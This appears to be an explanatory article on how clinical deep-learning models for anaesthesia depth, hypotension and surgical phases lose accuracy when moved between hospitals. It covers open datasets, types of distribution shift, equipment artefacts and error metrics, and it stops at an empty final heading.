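# Clinical deep-learning models across hospitals: training on a public surgical dataset and testing on local patients

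## What does it mean to train on a public surgical dataset and test on local patients?

Clinical deep-learning models are neural networks that turn medical recordings, such as brain waves, blood-pressure curves or surgical video, into an estimate or a warning. In the operating room, they can estimate the depth of anaesthesia, warn that blood pressure is about to fall, or recognise the current step of the operation. Few hospitals have enough recordings to train such a network, so researchers often train it on a public dataset from one hospital (the source dataset) and then test it on patients at another (the local cohort). Accuracy usually changes because the patients, equipment and clinical practice differ between the hospitals. The domain gap is the difference between the two datasets together with the resulting change in performance.

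Kavuncu, Yalvac and Basturk (2026) give a typical example in *A Multitask Time–Frequency Deep Learning Approach for Anesthesia Depth Monitoring*. Their network estimates the bispectral index (BIS), a score from 0 to 100 that a commercial monitor computes from the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the forehead. Anaesthetists usually aim for a BIS between 40 and 60. The training data came from VitalDB, an open collection of monitor recordings from operations in Seoul. Kavuncu and colleagues cut the EEG into 60-second windows, converted each window into a map of how strong each frequency was at each moment, and trained the network on 4,103 operations to reproduce the monitor's score. On 547 other Seoul operations, its estimates differed from the monitor's score by 3.27 points on average. They then ran the same network, unchanged, on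 24 patients at National Taiwan University Hospital (NTUH), where the average error was 4.69 points, 43% higher.

In Seoul, one test operation in four had an average error above 4.68, so the Taiwanese average of 4.69 is about where the worst quarter of Seoul cases begins. The loss of accuracy is real but not drastic. Kavuncu and colleagues call the Taiwanese test a pilot, and with 24 patients it is too small to be much more.

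### Why researchers borrow another hospital's data

Ordinary hospital records are a poor source for this kind of work. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) explain in *VitalDB, a high-fidelity multi-parameter vital signs database in surgical patients* that most electronic record systems store values too infrequently to show rapid changes during surgery, and that most discard the waveforms for cost or technical reasons. The Seoul team wrote its own recording software and connected laptops to the devices in 10 of the hospital's 31 operating rooms. They checked the recordings remotely every day for about a year, matched the files to the operation schedule every week, and had four anaesthesiologists look through every file. A hospital that only wants to test an existing model on its own patients is not going to repeat all this work.

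The data also needs labels, and the effort this takes differs a lot between tasks. A BIS monitor produces its own label once a second, so the effort goes into recording. Surgical video has no labels until somebody who understands the operation has watched it and marked where each step begins. In *Impact of data on generalization of AI for surgical intelligence applications*, Bar, Neimark and colleagues (2020) write that such video is scarce because of privacy rules and expensive because it needs skilled annotators. They add that nearly all earlier studies of machine learning on surgical performance used small sets of recordings, typically far fewer than 100.

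Privacy measures can also make the data a hospital does release less useful. The hospital's data review board had half of the patients randomly removed from INSPIRE, a second and much larger dataset from Seoul. The team also rounded vital signs and laboratory results to coarse percentiles so that nobody could recognise a patient from an unusual value. The rounding does little harm to a study of deaths after surgery, but it makes the data useless for a model that depends on the shape of a pulse wave.

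### The open datasets

Five datasets matter most for the three tasks.

| Dataset | Hospital | Years | Size | Contents | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VitalDB | Seoul National University Hospital | August 2016 to June 2017 | 6,388 operations | Waveforms at up to 500 Hz, EEG at 128 Hz, monitor values every 1 to 7 seconds | Open, CC BY 4.0 |
| INSPIRE | Seoul National University Hospital | 2011 to 2020 | 131,109 operations | Vital signs at 5-minute steps, laboratory results, drugs, diagnoses | Credentialed users only |
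| MOVER | University of California, Irvine Medical Center | 2015 to 2022 | 83,468 operations | Waveforms and hospital records | Signed data use agreement |
| NTUH set | National Taiwan University Hospital | Released 2018 | 24 patients, about 50 hours | One EEG lead at 128 Hz, BIS every 5 seconds | Open download |
| Cholec80 | University Hospital of Strasbourg | Released 2016 | 80 videos | Gallbladder removals with a phase label throughout | Non-commercial research |

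VitalDB is popular partly because its licence lets anyone copy, alter and sell work built on the data, provided they give credit. It is also unusually rich, with BIS recordings from 5,566 operations. Its case mix (the make-up of the cohort by age, sex, illness and type of operation) is narrow for a dataset of its size. All operations were non-cardiac, 77% were general surgery, and the median patient age was 59. Every patient was on the same model of bedside monitor. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that data from one institution and one ethnic group can lead an algorithm to overfit, or learn quirks of the sample that don't hold elsewhere.

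*INSPIRE, a publicly available research dataset for perioperative medicine* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents the INSPIRE dataset as a resource for testing existing models on new data. It can serve that purpose for a model from Boston or Beijing, but not for one trained on VitalDB, because both datasets come from the same hospital and INSPIRE's ten years include all of VitalDB's recording period. INSPIRE holds a random half of the hospital's eligible patients, so it probably includes about half of VitalDB's adults. It also takes more effort to obtain, because version 1.4.2, published under the same title (Lim and Lee, 2026), is open only to credentialed users who have completed a training course and signed an agreement.

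MOVER is the obvious dataset to pair with VitalDB because it comes from another continent, with different devices and patients. However, its two parts have different structures and come from different hospital record systems. *VitalBench* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for forecasting vital signs during surgery, could use only the part called SIS because the other part, EPIC, has no ventilator settings. Lim and colleagues point out that SIS gives each operation its own identifier, with nothing to link two operations on the same person. The benchmark has readings every 5 seconds from Seoul and every minute from Irvine. After filtering for quality and completeness, Cai and colleagues kept 962 of VitalDB's 6,388 operations and 3,221 from SIS. Such large reductions are common, so the published size of a dataset is a poor guide to how many patients a model learned from.

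The NTUH set is tiny but often used, because hardly any other public dataset has both raw EEG and BIS values. *SPOTR* (2026), a paper on training networks with unlabelled physiological signals, traces it to a 2018 release by Liu and colleagues. *Predicting depth of anaesthesia from single-channel EEG* (Kriplani, Kumar and Singh, 2026) describes the patients as 14 women and 10 men with a mean age of 44.5, all healthy or with only mild disease. They are younger and fitter than the Seoul patients, and they spent more than half of the recorded time below a BIS of 40, which counts as deep anaesthesia.

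Cholec80 contains videos of gallbladder removals by 13 surgeons at one centre. In 2020 Bar and colleagues called it the largest public dataset of its kind. Of the five datasets, only VitalDB and INSPIRE share a hospital.

### Anaesthetic depth, hypotension and surgical phases

Models of anaesthetic depth take a stretch of EEG and return a BIS value, or a class such as "too light" or "too deep". BIS is itself the output of an algorithm, much of which the manufacturer keeps secret. Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*, tried to reconstruct it from VitalDB. Their reconstruction sorts the patient into one of five ranges, using measures such as the share of nearly flat EEG and the strength of muscle activity, then applies a different linear formula in each range. It matched the monitor to within about 4 points. They also showed a case in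 which a burst of muscle activity pushed BIS above 60 with no matching change in the anaesthesia. A network with a low error on BIS therefore reproduces the monitor's output, including its mistakes, and none of these error figures measure whether the patient was unconscious.

Intraoperative hypotension commonly means a mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. A hypotension prediction model takes recent measurements, often the pressure wave from a catheter in an artery, and returns the probability that such an episode will begin within the next few minutes. The label comes from the later part of the same recording, so it needs no separate annotation. Some groups forecast the vital signs themselves instead of the event. Cai and colleagues, for instance, have their models predict future heart rate, blood pressure and other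 vital signs together.

Surgical phase recognition assigns every second of a video to a step of the operation. Bar and colleagues used seven steps for gallbladder removal, from preparation to final inspection. In their system, one network looks at a clip of about two and a half seconds around each second and returns a probability for each phase. A second network takes the whole sequence of these probabilities and smooths it into a plausible course of surgery. No standard list of phases exists. Bar and colleagues split one of Cholec80's phases in two and reorganised the closing ones, because surgeons in their videos often did not remove the gallbladder at the point where Cholec80's scheme places it. Some of a model's apparent errors at another hospital can therefore come from different definitions of where one phase ends and the next begins.

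### Three study designs that papers confuse

An internal test uses held-out patients from the source dataset, as with the 547 Seoul operations in the opening case. External validation uses patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. Authors do not always follow this distinction. Lee and colleagues, in their work on the BIS algorithm, write that they "externally validated" their formulas on a held-out fifth of the VitalDB cases, which is strictly an internal test.

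An internal test can overestimate a model's performance if the same patient appears in both the training and test sets. A patient-level split prevents this by keeping all recordings of one patient in the same set. VitalDB's 6,388 operations come from 6,090 patients, so a split by operation, such as the one Kavuncu and colleagues made, could put some patients in both sets. With fewer than 300 repeat operations, the effect is probably small. *Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag for Shift-Robust Intraoperative EEG* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping only one operation per patient.

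Once local patients enter the picture, there are three quite different things a researcher can do with them.

Direct transfer means applying the source-trained model to local patients without changing it. Kavuncu and colleagues did this properly, using averages from the Seoul training data even to rescale the Taiwanese EEG. They attribute the larger error to different recording hardware and clinical protocols. The hardware explanation is open to question, since both hospitals sampled the EEG at 128 Hz and used the same type of forehead sensor, the BIS Quatro. The number of EEG channels is a clearer mismatch. The network takes two, but Kriplani and colleagues describe the Taiwanese recordings as having one, and Kavuncu and colleagues do not explain how they filled the second.

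Fine-tuning means continuing to train a source-trained model on local labelled data. Bar and colleagues trained a baseline model without any videos from one of their medical centres, then continued training it with different numbers of videos from that centre. Unlike direct transfer, this shows what a hospital can gain by labelling some of its own cases. Cases used for fine-tuning cannot also be used for testing, so fewer patients remain for the test. Strictly speaking, testing on those remaining patients is also no longer external validation, because the hospital has supplied training data.

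Training from scratch on local data does not use the source dataset at all. Kriplani and colleagues did this with the same 24 Taiwanese patients. They cut the recordings into 5-second segments and first split the segments at random, so neighbouring seconds of one patient's EEG were in both the training and the test data. The average error was 4.50 BIS points. It was 6.03 when they tested only on patients who were not in the training data.

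With direct transfer, a network trained on thousands of patients in Seoul scored 4.69, where lower is better. A network trained on 24 local patients appears to beat it with the 4.50 from the careless split, but does much worse with the 6.03 from the proper split. The comparison is rough because the two research groups used different window lengths and different networks. Still, it suggests that a large foreign dataset can be more useful than a small local one, and it shows how easily a careless split hides that.

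It also matters which dataset is used for training and which for testing. *VitalBench* has a track in which models trained at one centre are tested on data from the other. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* reverses the usual roles. The model comes from a local hospital, and 626 VitalDB patients serve as the external test set. A results table that lists "VitalDB" next to a second hospital may describe any of these arrangements.

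### How to read the error figures

For a continuous target such as BIS, most papers give the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE). Suppose a model is off by 2, 3, 1 and 10 points on four windows. The MAE is the plain average of the misses:

(2 + 3 + 1 + 10) / 4 = 4

For the RMSE one squares the misses, averages the squares and takes the root:

√((4 + 9 + 1 + 100) / 4) = √28.5 ≈ 5.3

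If the model were off by exactly 4 points every time, the MAE and RMSE would both be 4. The gap between them therefore shows how much a few large errors dominate. In the opening case, the MAE rose by 43% between Seoul and Taiwan, but the RMSE rose by only 21%, from 5.48 to 6.63. So typical errors grew, and very large errors do not account for most of the loss of accuracy. A network that reads somewhat too high or too low for every patient would produce this pattern, though other faults could too.

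For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is the AUROC (many papers write AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. For example, a model might predict risks of 0.9 and 0.4 for two patients who become hypotensive, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three who do not. The patient at 0.9 ranks above all three of the patients who do not become hypotensive, and the patient at 0.4 ranks above two of them. The model therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

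AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. If all five risks were divided by ten, it would still be 0.83, but no patient would have a predicted risk above 9% and an alarm set at 50% would never sound. AUROC also doesn't measure how many alarms a model raises. In Seoul, the network of Kavuncu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting, three minutes ahead, the moment when BIS first climbs to 60. It also produced a median of 3.9 alert episodes per hour, although each operation by definition contained at most one such moment.

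Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which the AUROC does not measure. If a model gives a 20% risk of hypotension for each of 100 windows and hypotension follows in about 20 of them, the model is well calibrated at that level. If at another hospital it follows in only 8, the model overstates the risk there by a factor of two and a half, though its AUROC may be unchanged. Calibration is often the first property to deteriorate when a model moves to another hospital, because it depends directly on how common the outcome is. Kavuncu and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.91 for deep and 0.95 for light anaesthesia in their Taiwanese patients, but no sensitivity, specificity or calibration. Readers can tell from these figures that the network still ranks those patients well, but not whether an alarm threshold chosen in Seoul would work in Taiwan.

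## Why does a model see different data at another hospital?

Statisticians describe the differences in patients, equipment and practice between two hospitals by asking which part of a probability distribution has changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for the model's input, such as a minute of EEG, and y for the label, such as the BIS value or whether hypotension follows. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two at one hospital, and it factors in two ways:

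P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. On the right, P(y) is how common each label is, and P(x|y) is how often each input occurs among patients with that label. A prediction model estimates P(y|x) at the source hospital.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a hospital uses the same BIS monitor as the hospital in Seoul but keeps its patients more deeply anaesthetised. Its recordings contain more of the large, slow waves of deep anaesthesia, but the monitor still gives the same stretch of EEG the same score as in Seoul. The relation the model learned remains correct, but its average error can grow because most of its input is now a kind of EEG that may have been rare in its training data. The deeply anaesthetised Taiwanese patients may be an example.

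Under label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose that at every hospital a certain dip in the pressure curve appears before 40% of hypotensive episodes and in 10% of all other stretches of recording. Where hypotension follows 10% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the risk after such a dip:

(0.4 × 0.10) / (0.4 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

At a hospital where hypotension follows only 4% of the time, the same dip means much less:

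(0.4 × 0.04) / (0.4 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.96) ≈ 0.14

A model trained at the first hospital would still predict 31%, more than double the true risk. Its AUROC would not change, because patients with the dip are still at higher risk than those without it.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. Suppose the anaesthetists at one hospital give a drug to raise the blood pressure as soon as it starts to fall, while those at another wait until it nears 65 mmHg. The same falling curve will end in recorded hypotension more often at the second hospital. A model can't learn this from more of the first hospital's data, because the difference lies in what the staff do next. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) also uses a change of treatment protocol as its example, and defines concept shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x), the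 distribution of the inputs, stays constant. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, allows P(x) to change too. This looser definition suits surgery better, since a hospital that treats early will also record fewer long falls in pressure.

Differences in equipment can cause both covariate shift and concept shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners and acquisition protocols among the causes of covariate shift, and EEG amplifiers seem to belong there too. Now suppose a hospital records the EEG through a separate amplifier that reads 20% higher than the BIS monitor. A wave recorded at 60 microvolts is then only 50 microvolts at the forehead, and the monitor scores it as a 50-microvolt wave. The same recorded input now implies a different label, which is concept shift, although neither the brain nor the BIS algorithm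 has changed. Mixtures of the two shifts are common, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* warns that methods designed for only one of them cannot correct such mixtures.

### From the forehead to the model's input

An EEG channel is the voltage difference between two points on the head, so moving either electrode changes the waveform. The montage is the choice of electrodes and of which pairs to compare, and even one hospital can use several montages. *Multitaper spectra recorded during GABAergic anesthetic unconsciousness* (Abel, Badgeley and colleagues, 2021) combined data from ten volunteers recorded with a 64-channel research system and 44 surgical patients recorded with the four-electrode forehead strip of SedLine, a competitor of the BIS monitor.

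Software can convert some montages but not others. In *RobustSeiz*, a test of EEG seizure detectors, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) could convert 19 channels with a common reference into 18 differences between neighbouring electrodes without error. The reverse is impossible, because subtraction discards whatever the two electrodes had in common. They therefore could not test detectors that need the common reference on datasets that store only the differences.

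The montage may matter less than one would expect if the training data is varied. In *U-Sleep's resilience to AASM guidelines*, Fiorillo, Monachino and colleagues (2023) found a bug in a well-known network for scoring sleep stages. Its training code had been picking random electrode pairs instead of the pairs that clinical guidelines recommend. They retrained it with the correct pairs and tested both versions, each trained on a large collection of public sleep studies, on 8,884 recordings from a hospital in Bern. Both scored 72.9 out of 100 on the F1 measure, which penalises missed and false detections, though they differed on individual sleep stages. When the network was trained only on Bern data, it scored 77.6 on other Bern recordings but 69.9 on the public studies, even though the Bern patients had a very wide range of ages and sleep disorders. Like the Bern data, VitalDB covers thousands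 of patients but only one hospital.

Amplifiers and their filters vary a great deal among the recordings used by Abel and colleagues, by Jia (2026) in *Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag*, and by Dragovic, Ostertag and colleagues (2026) in *Spectral Differences of Anesthetic Agents*.

| Recordings | Equipment | Samples per second | Feature of the signal | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
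| VitalDB, Seoul | BIS Vista | 128 | Electrode test at 64 Hz every ten minutes | Jia |
| Endoscopy patients, Germany | Philips IntelliVue | 125 | 50 Hz mains hum | Jia |
| Surgical patients, Chile | Amplifier that keeps constant voltages | 1,000 | Offsets of 3.2 to 17.4 millivolts | Jia |
| Volunteers, Boston | BrainVision | 5,000 | 0.016 to 1,000 Hz | Abel and colleagues |
| Surgical patients, Boston | SedLine | 250 | 0.5 to 92 Hz | Abel and colleagues |
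| Surgical patients, Munich | NIM-Eclipse | 250 | Filter removes frequencies below 1 Hz | Dragovic and colleagues |

A filter that starts at 1 Hz weakens the slowest brain waves. The frequency maps of Kavuncu and colleagues start at 0 Hz and go up in steps of 0.5 Hz, so the filter would make their lowest rows much fainter in Munich than in training, regardless of the patient.

Sometimes a quality check rejects the data before the network receives it. In the eight Chilean recordings, the electrodes added a constant voltage, or offset, hundreds of times larger than a typical brain wave. A conventional amplitude limit rejected 98.7% of Jia's half-minute segments. When Jia removed the mains hum and the offset before applying the limit, 74% were usable. Kavuncu and colleagues discard any window with amplitudes above 1,500 microvolts, which would eliminate a recording with an offset of 3,200 microvolts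 unless someone subtracted the offset first.

Mains electricity adds a hum at 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in Korea, Taiwan and North America. The hum cannot explain much of the loss in Taiwan, since both hospitals have 60 Hz mains and the network uses nothing above 45 Hz. It matters more for models that use higher frequencies, and for hospitals whose notch filter (a filter that removes one narrow band) has the wrong setting. A 50 Hz notch in a 60 Hz country removes some genuine signal and leaves the hum. If a device takes 100 samples per second without filtering first, a 60 Hz hum appears as a 40 Hz wave, inside the range that an anaesthesia model uses.

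A cruder error occurs when nobody resamples the local recording to the rate used in training. A 10 Hz wave recorded at 250 samples per second takes 25 samples per cycle. A network trained on 128 samples per second would treat the same 25 samples as a wave of 128/25, or about 5 Hz. The alpha rhythm typical of a propofol anaesthetic would then look like theta, a slower rhythm. Resampling fixes this but cannot restore frequencies that the local device never recorded.

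These differences usually occur together. *Foundation Models for Epileptogenic Zone Identification in Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* (2026) describes moving a model from Montreal to Brno, where the sampling rate, electrode type, mains frequency and power spectrum all differed, and the recordings available for training were about 14 times shorter. A single accuracy figure from Brno cannot show which of these differences reduced the model's accuracy.

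Controlled experiments can show how a particular change in the recordings affects a model. Mohammadi and Zarei tested four trained seizure detectors on recordings altered in one way at a time. Adding electrode-contact noise, the slow, wandering noise of a drying electrode, cut one detector's sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.06. It missed nearly every seizure and gave no warning that it was failing. Other changes delayed the alarms that still sounded by up to 62 seconds. Accuracy on clean recordings did not predict which detectors would withstand the changes. The numbers do not apply to anaesthetic depth, which is a different problem, but the electrodes and amplifiers fail in the same ways.

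About every ten minutes, the BIS monitor sends a small 64 Hz current through the electrodes to check their contact with the skin, and this pulse appears in the EEG. Jia found that ordinary filtering turns it into several seconds of apparently flat EEG, which normally indicates extremely deep anaesthesia, although the monitor correctly reported none. These false flat stretches affected roughly 4 to 5% of the half-minute windows that Jia checked in VitalDB. A network trained on these recordings might learn to ignore short flat stretches and then ignore real ones at another hospital, though that last step is conjecture. Anyone who trains on VitalDB can avoid the risk by masking the pulses before filtering. In Jia's tests, this removed about 98% of the false flat windows and kept about 99% of those with genuine deep suppression.

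### Arterial lines, cuffs and smoothed numbers

Continuous blood pressure monitoring uses a catheter in the artery, connected by a fluid-filled tube to a pressure sensor. Air bubbles, clots or soft tubing damp the wave, which lowers the recorded peak and raises the recorded trough. Too little damping raises the peak and lowers the trough. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) barely changes in either case, so a model that uses only MAP is little affected, but one that uses the shape of the wave may mistake the effect of a bubble for a change in the patient's arteries. Sensor height does affect MAP. If the sensor hangs 10 cm too low, every reading is about 7 to 8 mmHg too high, enough to hide a good deal of hypotension.

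Many patients have their blood pressure measured only by an inflatable arm cuff. The monitor repeats the last cuff reading until the next inflation, so the data only looks continuous. Among 455 VitalDB patients with cuffs, Jia found that 98.9% of the stored readings, which arrive every 2 seconds, were repeats. Real measurements came about every two and a half minutes. A model trained on arterial lines would receive values that stay constant between inflations and then jump, while the patient's actual pressure keeps changing.

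Monitors also smooth the values they display. Kavuncu and colleagues explain that BIS monitors average over roughly the past 60 seconds. If the unsmoothed index falls steadily from 60 to 40 over a minute, a 60-second average still reads 50 at the end of that minute. A network trained to match this delayed number learns the delay along with the depth of anesthesia, and will appear to be off by up to 10 points when compared with a monitor that responds immediately.

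The delay can also make a forecasting model look better than it is. BIS monitors report a suppression ratio, the share of nearly flat EEG over the past 63 seconds. Jia set up the task of predicting, up to five minutes ahead, when this ratio would rise above 5%. Such a rise followed 1.94% of the windows according to the monitor, but only 0.82% when the ratio was measured directly from the EEG. Some of the apparent forecasting was therefore only predicting that the monitor's ratio would rise to reflect flat EEG that had already occurred.

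### What a 20% difference in gain does

Gain is the factor by which the recording system enlarges the signal, and its effect on a typical network is easy to calculate. Kavuncu and colleagues convert EEG power to a logarithmic scale and then standardise it, in Taiwan as in Seoul, by subtracting the mean of the Seoul training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose another hospital's system records every voltage 20% larger, perhaps because of a wrong conversion factor in the export software. Power is the square of amplitude, so it rises by a factor of 1.2² = 1.44. On the decibel scale this is

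10 × log₁₀(1.44) ≈ 1.58 dB

The logarithm turns a multiplication into an addition, so every cell of the frequency map rises by the same amount, about 1.6 dB. If the source standard deviation is 6 dB, a round number chosen for this example, each standardised value rises by

1.58 / 6 ≈ 0.26

A shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation is small for any single cell, but it affects every cell in each channel's map (91 frequencies by 117 time steps, or more than 10,000 cells). The shift is in the same direction for every cell and every patient, so averaging over cells or patients does not cancel it. The input resembles that of a patient with stronger brain waves, and strong slow waves are a sign of deep anaesthesia, so the network might estimate a BIS that is too low. The size of this error would depend on whether the network learned to rely on absolute power or on the balance between slow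 and fast waves.

One remedy is to standardise each patient with that patient's own mean m and standard deviation s. If L is the correct log power of a cell, the extra 1.6 dB appears in both the cell and the mean, and drops out:

((L + 1.6) − (m + 1.6)) / s = (L − m) / s

Mohammadi and Zarei tested four detectors. Two of them rescale each channel in a similar way over the whole recording, so a constant gain error cannot affect them. The other two use the voltages without rescaling them.

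How much information is lost depends on which average one subtracts. A single mean over the whole map removes only the overall strength of the signal. Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Cross-Anesthetic ECoG State Decoding Fails at the Decision Threshold, Not the Representation*, rescaled each recording in a similar way and note that this leaves roughly the share of power in each frequency band, which is still informative. Subtracting a separate mean for each frequency removes more. Suppose one patient's BIS stays near 35 for the whole operation and another's stays near 50. After subtraction, both have an average of zero at every frequency, so the network can detect when each patient was deeper than usual but not that the first was deeper throughout. At a hospital that tends to keep patients deep, this discards the overall depth of anesthesia, which the monitor is meant to measure.

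Standardising each short window separately also hides nearly flat EEG, because it stretches a window of faint noise to normal size. Standardising over the whole recording avoids this, but the average of a whole operation is not available until the operation is over. Jia instead divides the lowest voltages at each moment by a typical signal strength from the past five minutes. This cancels a constant gain, works in real time and still shows a sudden collapse of the signal, but if a patient's EEG stays suppressed for longer than five minutes, the suppressed signal gradually becomes the baseline.

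### Different drugs and different habits

Hospitals with identical equipment can still record different EEG patterns because they give different anaesthetics. Dragovic and colleagues compared 49 patients in Munich on intravenous propofol with 59 who inhaled sevoflurane or desflurane, using one clean minute of each recording from near the middle of the operation. The main rhythm over the forehead peaked at 10.6 Hz with propofol and at 8.6 Hz with the inhaled drugs. A slower component, roughly in the theta range, made up 19.5% of the total amplitude with propofol and 25.1% with the inhaled drugs.

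The anaesthetists chose the doses, so the patients on inhaled drugs may simply have been more deeply anaesthetised. To address this, Dragovic and colleagues compared patients with a similar spectral edge frequency, an index of depth defined as the frequency below which 95% of the power lies. The two rhythms still peaked about 1.5 Hz apart. This check is helpful but imperfect, because the spectral edge also depends on the drug. In Abel and colleagues' study, the sevoflurane patients had more invasive operations than the propofol patients, so a hospital that prefers one drug may also have a different mix of cases. The patients' age also affects these rhythms.

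A network trained on all of VitalDB has examples of both kinds of anaesthetic. Jia found suitable recordings from 3,214 patients on propofol with the painkiller remifentanil, and from 2,046 on inhaled drugs alone. Training on only one group is riskier, because the drug also determines which data channels exist. Jia trained a model to predict flat EEG from the brain waves and the settings of the propofol pump, then applied it to patients who had no propofol pump. With the missing channels filled with zeros, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.055 for flat EEG measured directly from the signal, compared with about 0.003 for guessing. The model had been trained on data where a zero meant no drug, but these patients were receiving a different drug. A model trained without the pump channels scored 0.082, with no detectable difference from a model trained on inhaled drugs and their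 measured concentrations.

Ketamine is a more extreme case, because it acts on different receptors and adds fast brain waves, whereas most anaesthetics slow the EEG. Zhang and Zhou recorded from the surface of the brain in mice under five drugs, trained a simple model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. When ketamine was left out of training, the model still ranked anaesthetised recordings above awake ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. But the threshold that had worked for the other drugs classified all of the anaesthetised ketamine recordings as awake. There were only five such recordings, from three mice that also supplied training data for the other drugs, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform on new animals or patients.

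Zhang and Zhou cite a study in which BIS rose from 33 to 46 when patients under sevoflurane also received ketamine. The type of shift depends on the label. If the network estimates BIS, this is covariate shift, because the EEG is unusual but the monitor applies the same formula. A good network should therefore reproduce the misleading rise. It is concept shift for a network that estimates unconsciousness, because the same EEG now accompanies a different patient state.

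### A lung-surgery model that lost accuracy in Seoul

Hospitals' habits outside the operating room can matter as much as the drugs they use. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* describes a penalised logistic regression that predicts which patients will stay in hospital for more than four days after part of a lung is removed. The model weights 13 facts, such as age, haemoglobin and the type of operation, adds them up and converts the sum to a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. Even a model this simple can fail at another hospital, so the domain gap is not limited to deep learning.

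The model, trained on 536 patients at Shanghai Chest Hospital, had an AUROC of 0.72 on 184 patients from the following year at the same hospital, but 0.62 on the 626 VitalDB patients. Its probabilities also became too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.57 instead of the ideal 1. This means that the differences in risk between patients, measured in log-odds, were only 57% as large as the model predicted. Leaving aside any overall bias, a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to a true risk of about 69%.

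Long stays were about equally common in the Shanghai training data (46.5%) and in Seoul (49.7%), so label shift can hardly be responsible. Case mix differed far more. Lobectomy, the removal of a whole lobe, made up 13% of the Shanghai training operations and 53% of those in Seoul. Only 13% of patients in Shanghai went to intensive care, compared with 61% in Seoul, which suggests different routines after surgery and not just sicker patients. Discharge rules, chest drain management and bed availability can all change how long the same patient stays.

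A stay of "more than four days" may also mean different things at the two hospitals. In the Seoul data, length of stay is measured from the end of the operation to discharge, in fractions of a day. The Shanghai records don't show when the count starts or how it is rounded. If Shanghai rounds down to whole days, a stay of 4.3 days would be recorded there as 4 and counted as short, while in Seoul it would count as long.

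A second version of the model also used mean arterial pressure, which differed between the two hospitals. In Shanghai the typical patient had almost no recorded time below 65 mmHg, while most patients in Seoul had some, even though the average pressure was higher in Seoul (85 against 80 mmHg). Much of this contrast came from the recording method. The Shanghai system stored one value every five minutes, after anaesthetists had corrected artefacts by hand, whereas VitalDB stores one every few seconds and catches brief dips. When the team limited the Seoul data to the operation itself and reduced it to one median value every five minutes, 71% of patients had no recorded pressure below 65 mmHg, close to the 68% in Shanghai. This did not improve predictions in Seoul. The original version, which used no intraoperative pressure, had lost about as much accuracy, so the recording method cannot have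 been the main cause. The team could not separate the effects of case mix, discharge practice and overfitting, but overfitting is a serious possibility with only 536 training patients.

### When the label changes

A hospital that uses a different brain monitor also has different labels for the model to predict. The Narcotrend monitor, like BIS, analyses EEG from the forehead, but *Processed EEG for personalized dosing of anesthetics during general anesthesia* explains that it works with ordinary ECG electrodes and sorts the recording into lettered stages, which go back to a 1937 classification of sleep. The manufacturer later added an index from 0 to 100. This index looks like BIS, but according to *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia*, the two correlate but are not identical in some ranges, so direct conversion is not adequate. *Evaluating the performance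 of the NarcotrendR EEG index during anaesthesia* cites comparisons in which the two monitors agreed only about half the time on whether anaesthesia was in the adequate range.

The disagreement can be larger still with GE's Entropy monitor. *Impact of age on the reliability of GE Entropy™ module indices* cites a study in which patients with a BIS of 40 or 50 had Entropy values of about 20 to 25, so the same EEG indicated adequate anesthesia on one monitor and overly deep anesthesia on the other. A network that reproduced BIS perfectly would appear to be off by 15 to 30 points at a hospital that uses Entropy. Better EEG processing would not help, because the network's estimate of BIS is already right. The hospital would have to record BIS for the test, retrain the network on Entropy values, or compare both indices with a clinical sign, such as whether the patient responds to a command.

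Hospitals can also use different criteria for the same diagnosis. In *Quantifying Domain Shift in 3D-CNNs for Heart-Sound-Based Pulmonary Hypertension Detection*, Giordano, Costa and colleagues took a network that detects high pressure in the lung arteries from heart sounds and moved it between two Portuguese hospitals. The first hospital diagnosed the condition from a mean pressure above 25 mmHg or a systolic pressure above 30 mmHg, measured with a catheter. The second used a mean above 20 mmHg, or an ultrasound estimate for the many patients who had no catheter measurement. A patient with a mean of 22 mmHg could therefore be labelled healthy at the first hospital and ill at the second. The stethoscopes, sampling rates and background noise also differed, and the patients at the first hospital were sedated.

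The model's AUROC fell from 0.89 at the first hospital to 0.66 at the second. Domain gap explains only part of that drop, since the second hospital's recordings and diagnoses were noisier, and even a network trained on its own 93 patients reached only 0.48, no better than guessing. Giordano and colleagues used ordinary descriptive statistics to compare the inputs from the two hospitals and found no notable difference.

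## How much accuracy do anaesthesia-depth models lose at another hospital?

Comparing the inputs from two hospitals reveals little about how much accuracy a model will lose, so measuring the loss requires testing the model on local patients. Such tests are rare, and Cai and colleagues note that most work on forecasting vital signs during surgery is confined to a single hospital. The EEG network from the opening example is the most detailed case for anaesthetic depth, and it shows how such a model uses its input.

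### From a minute of EEG to a BIS value

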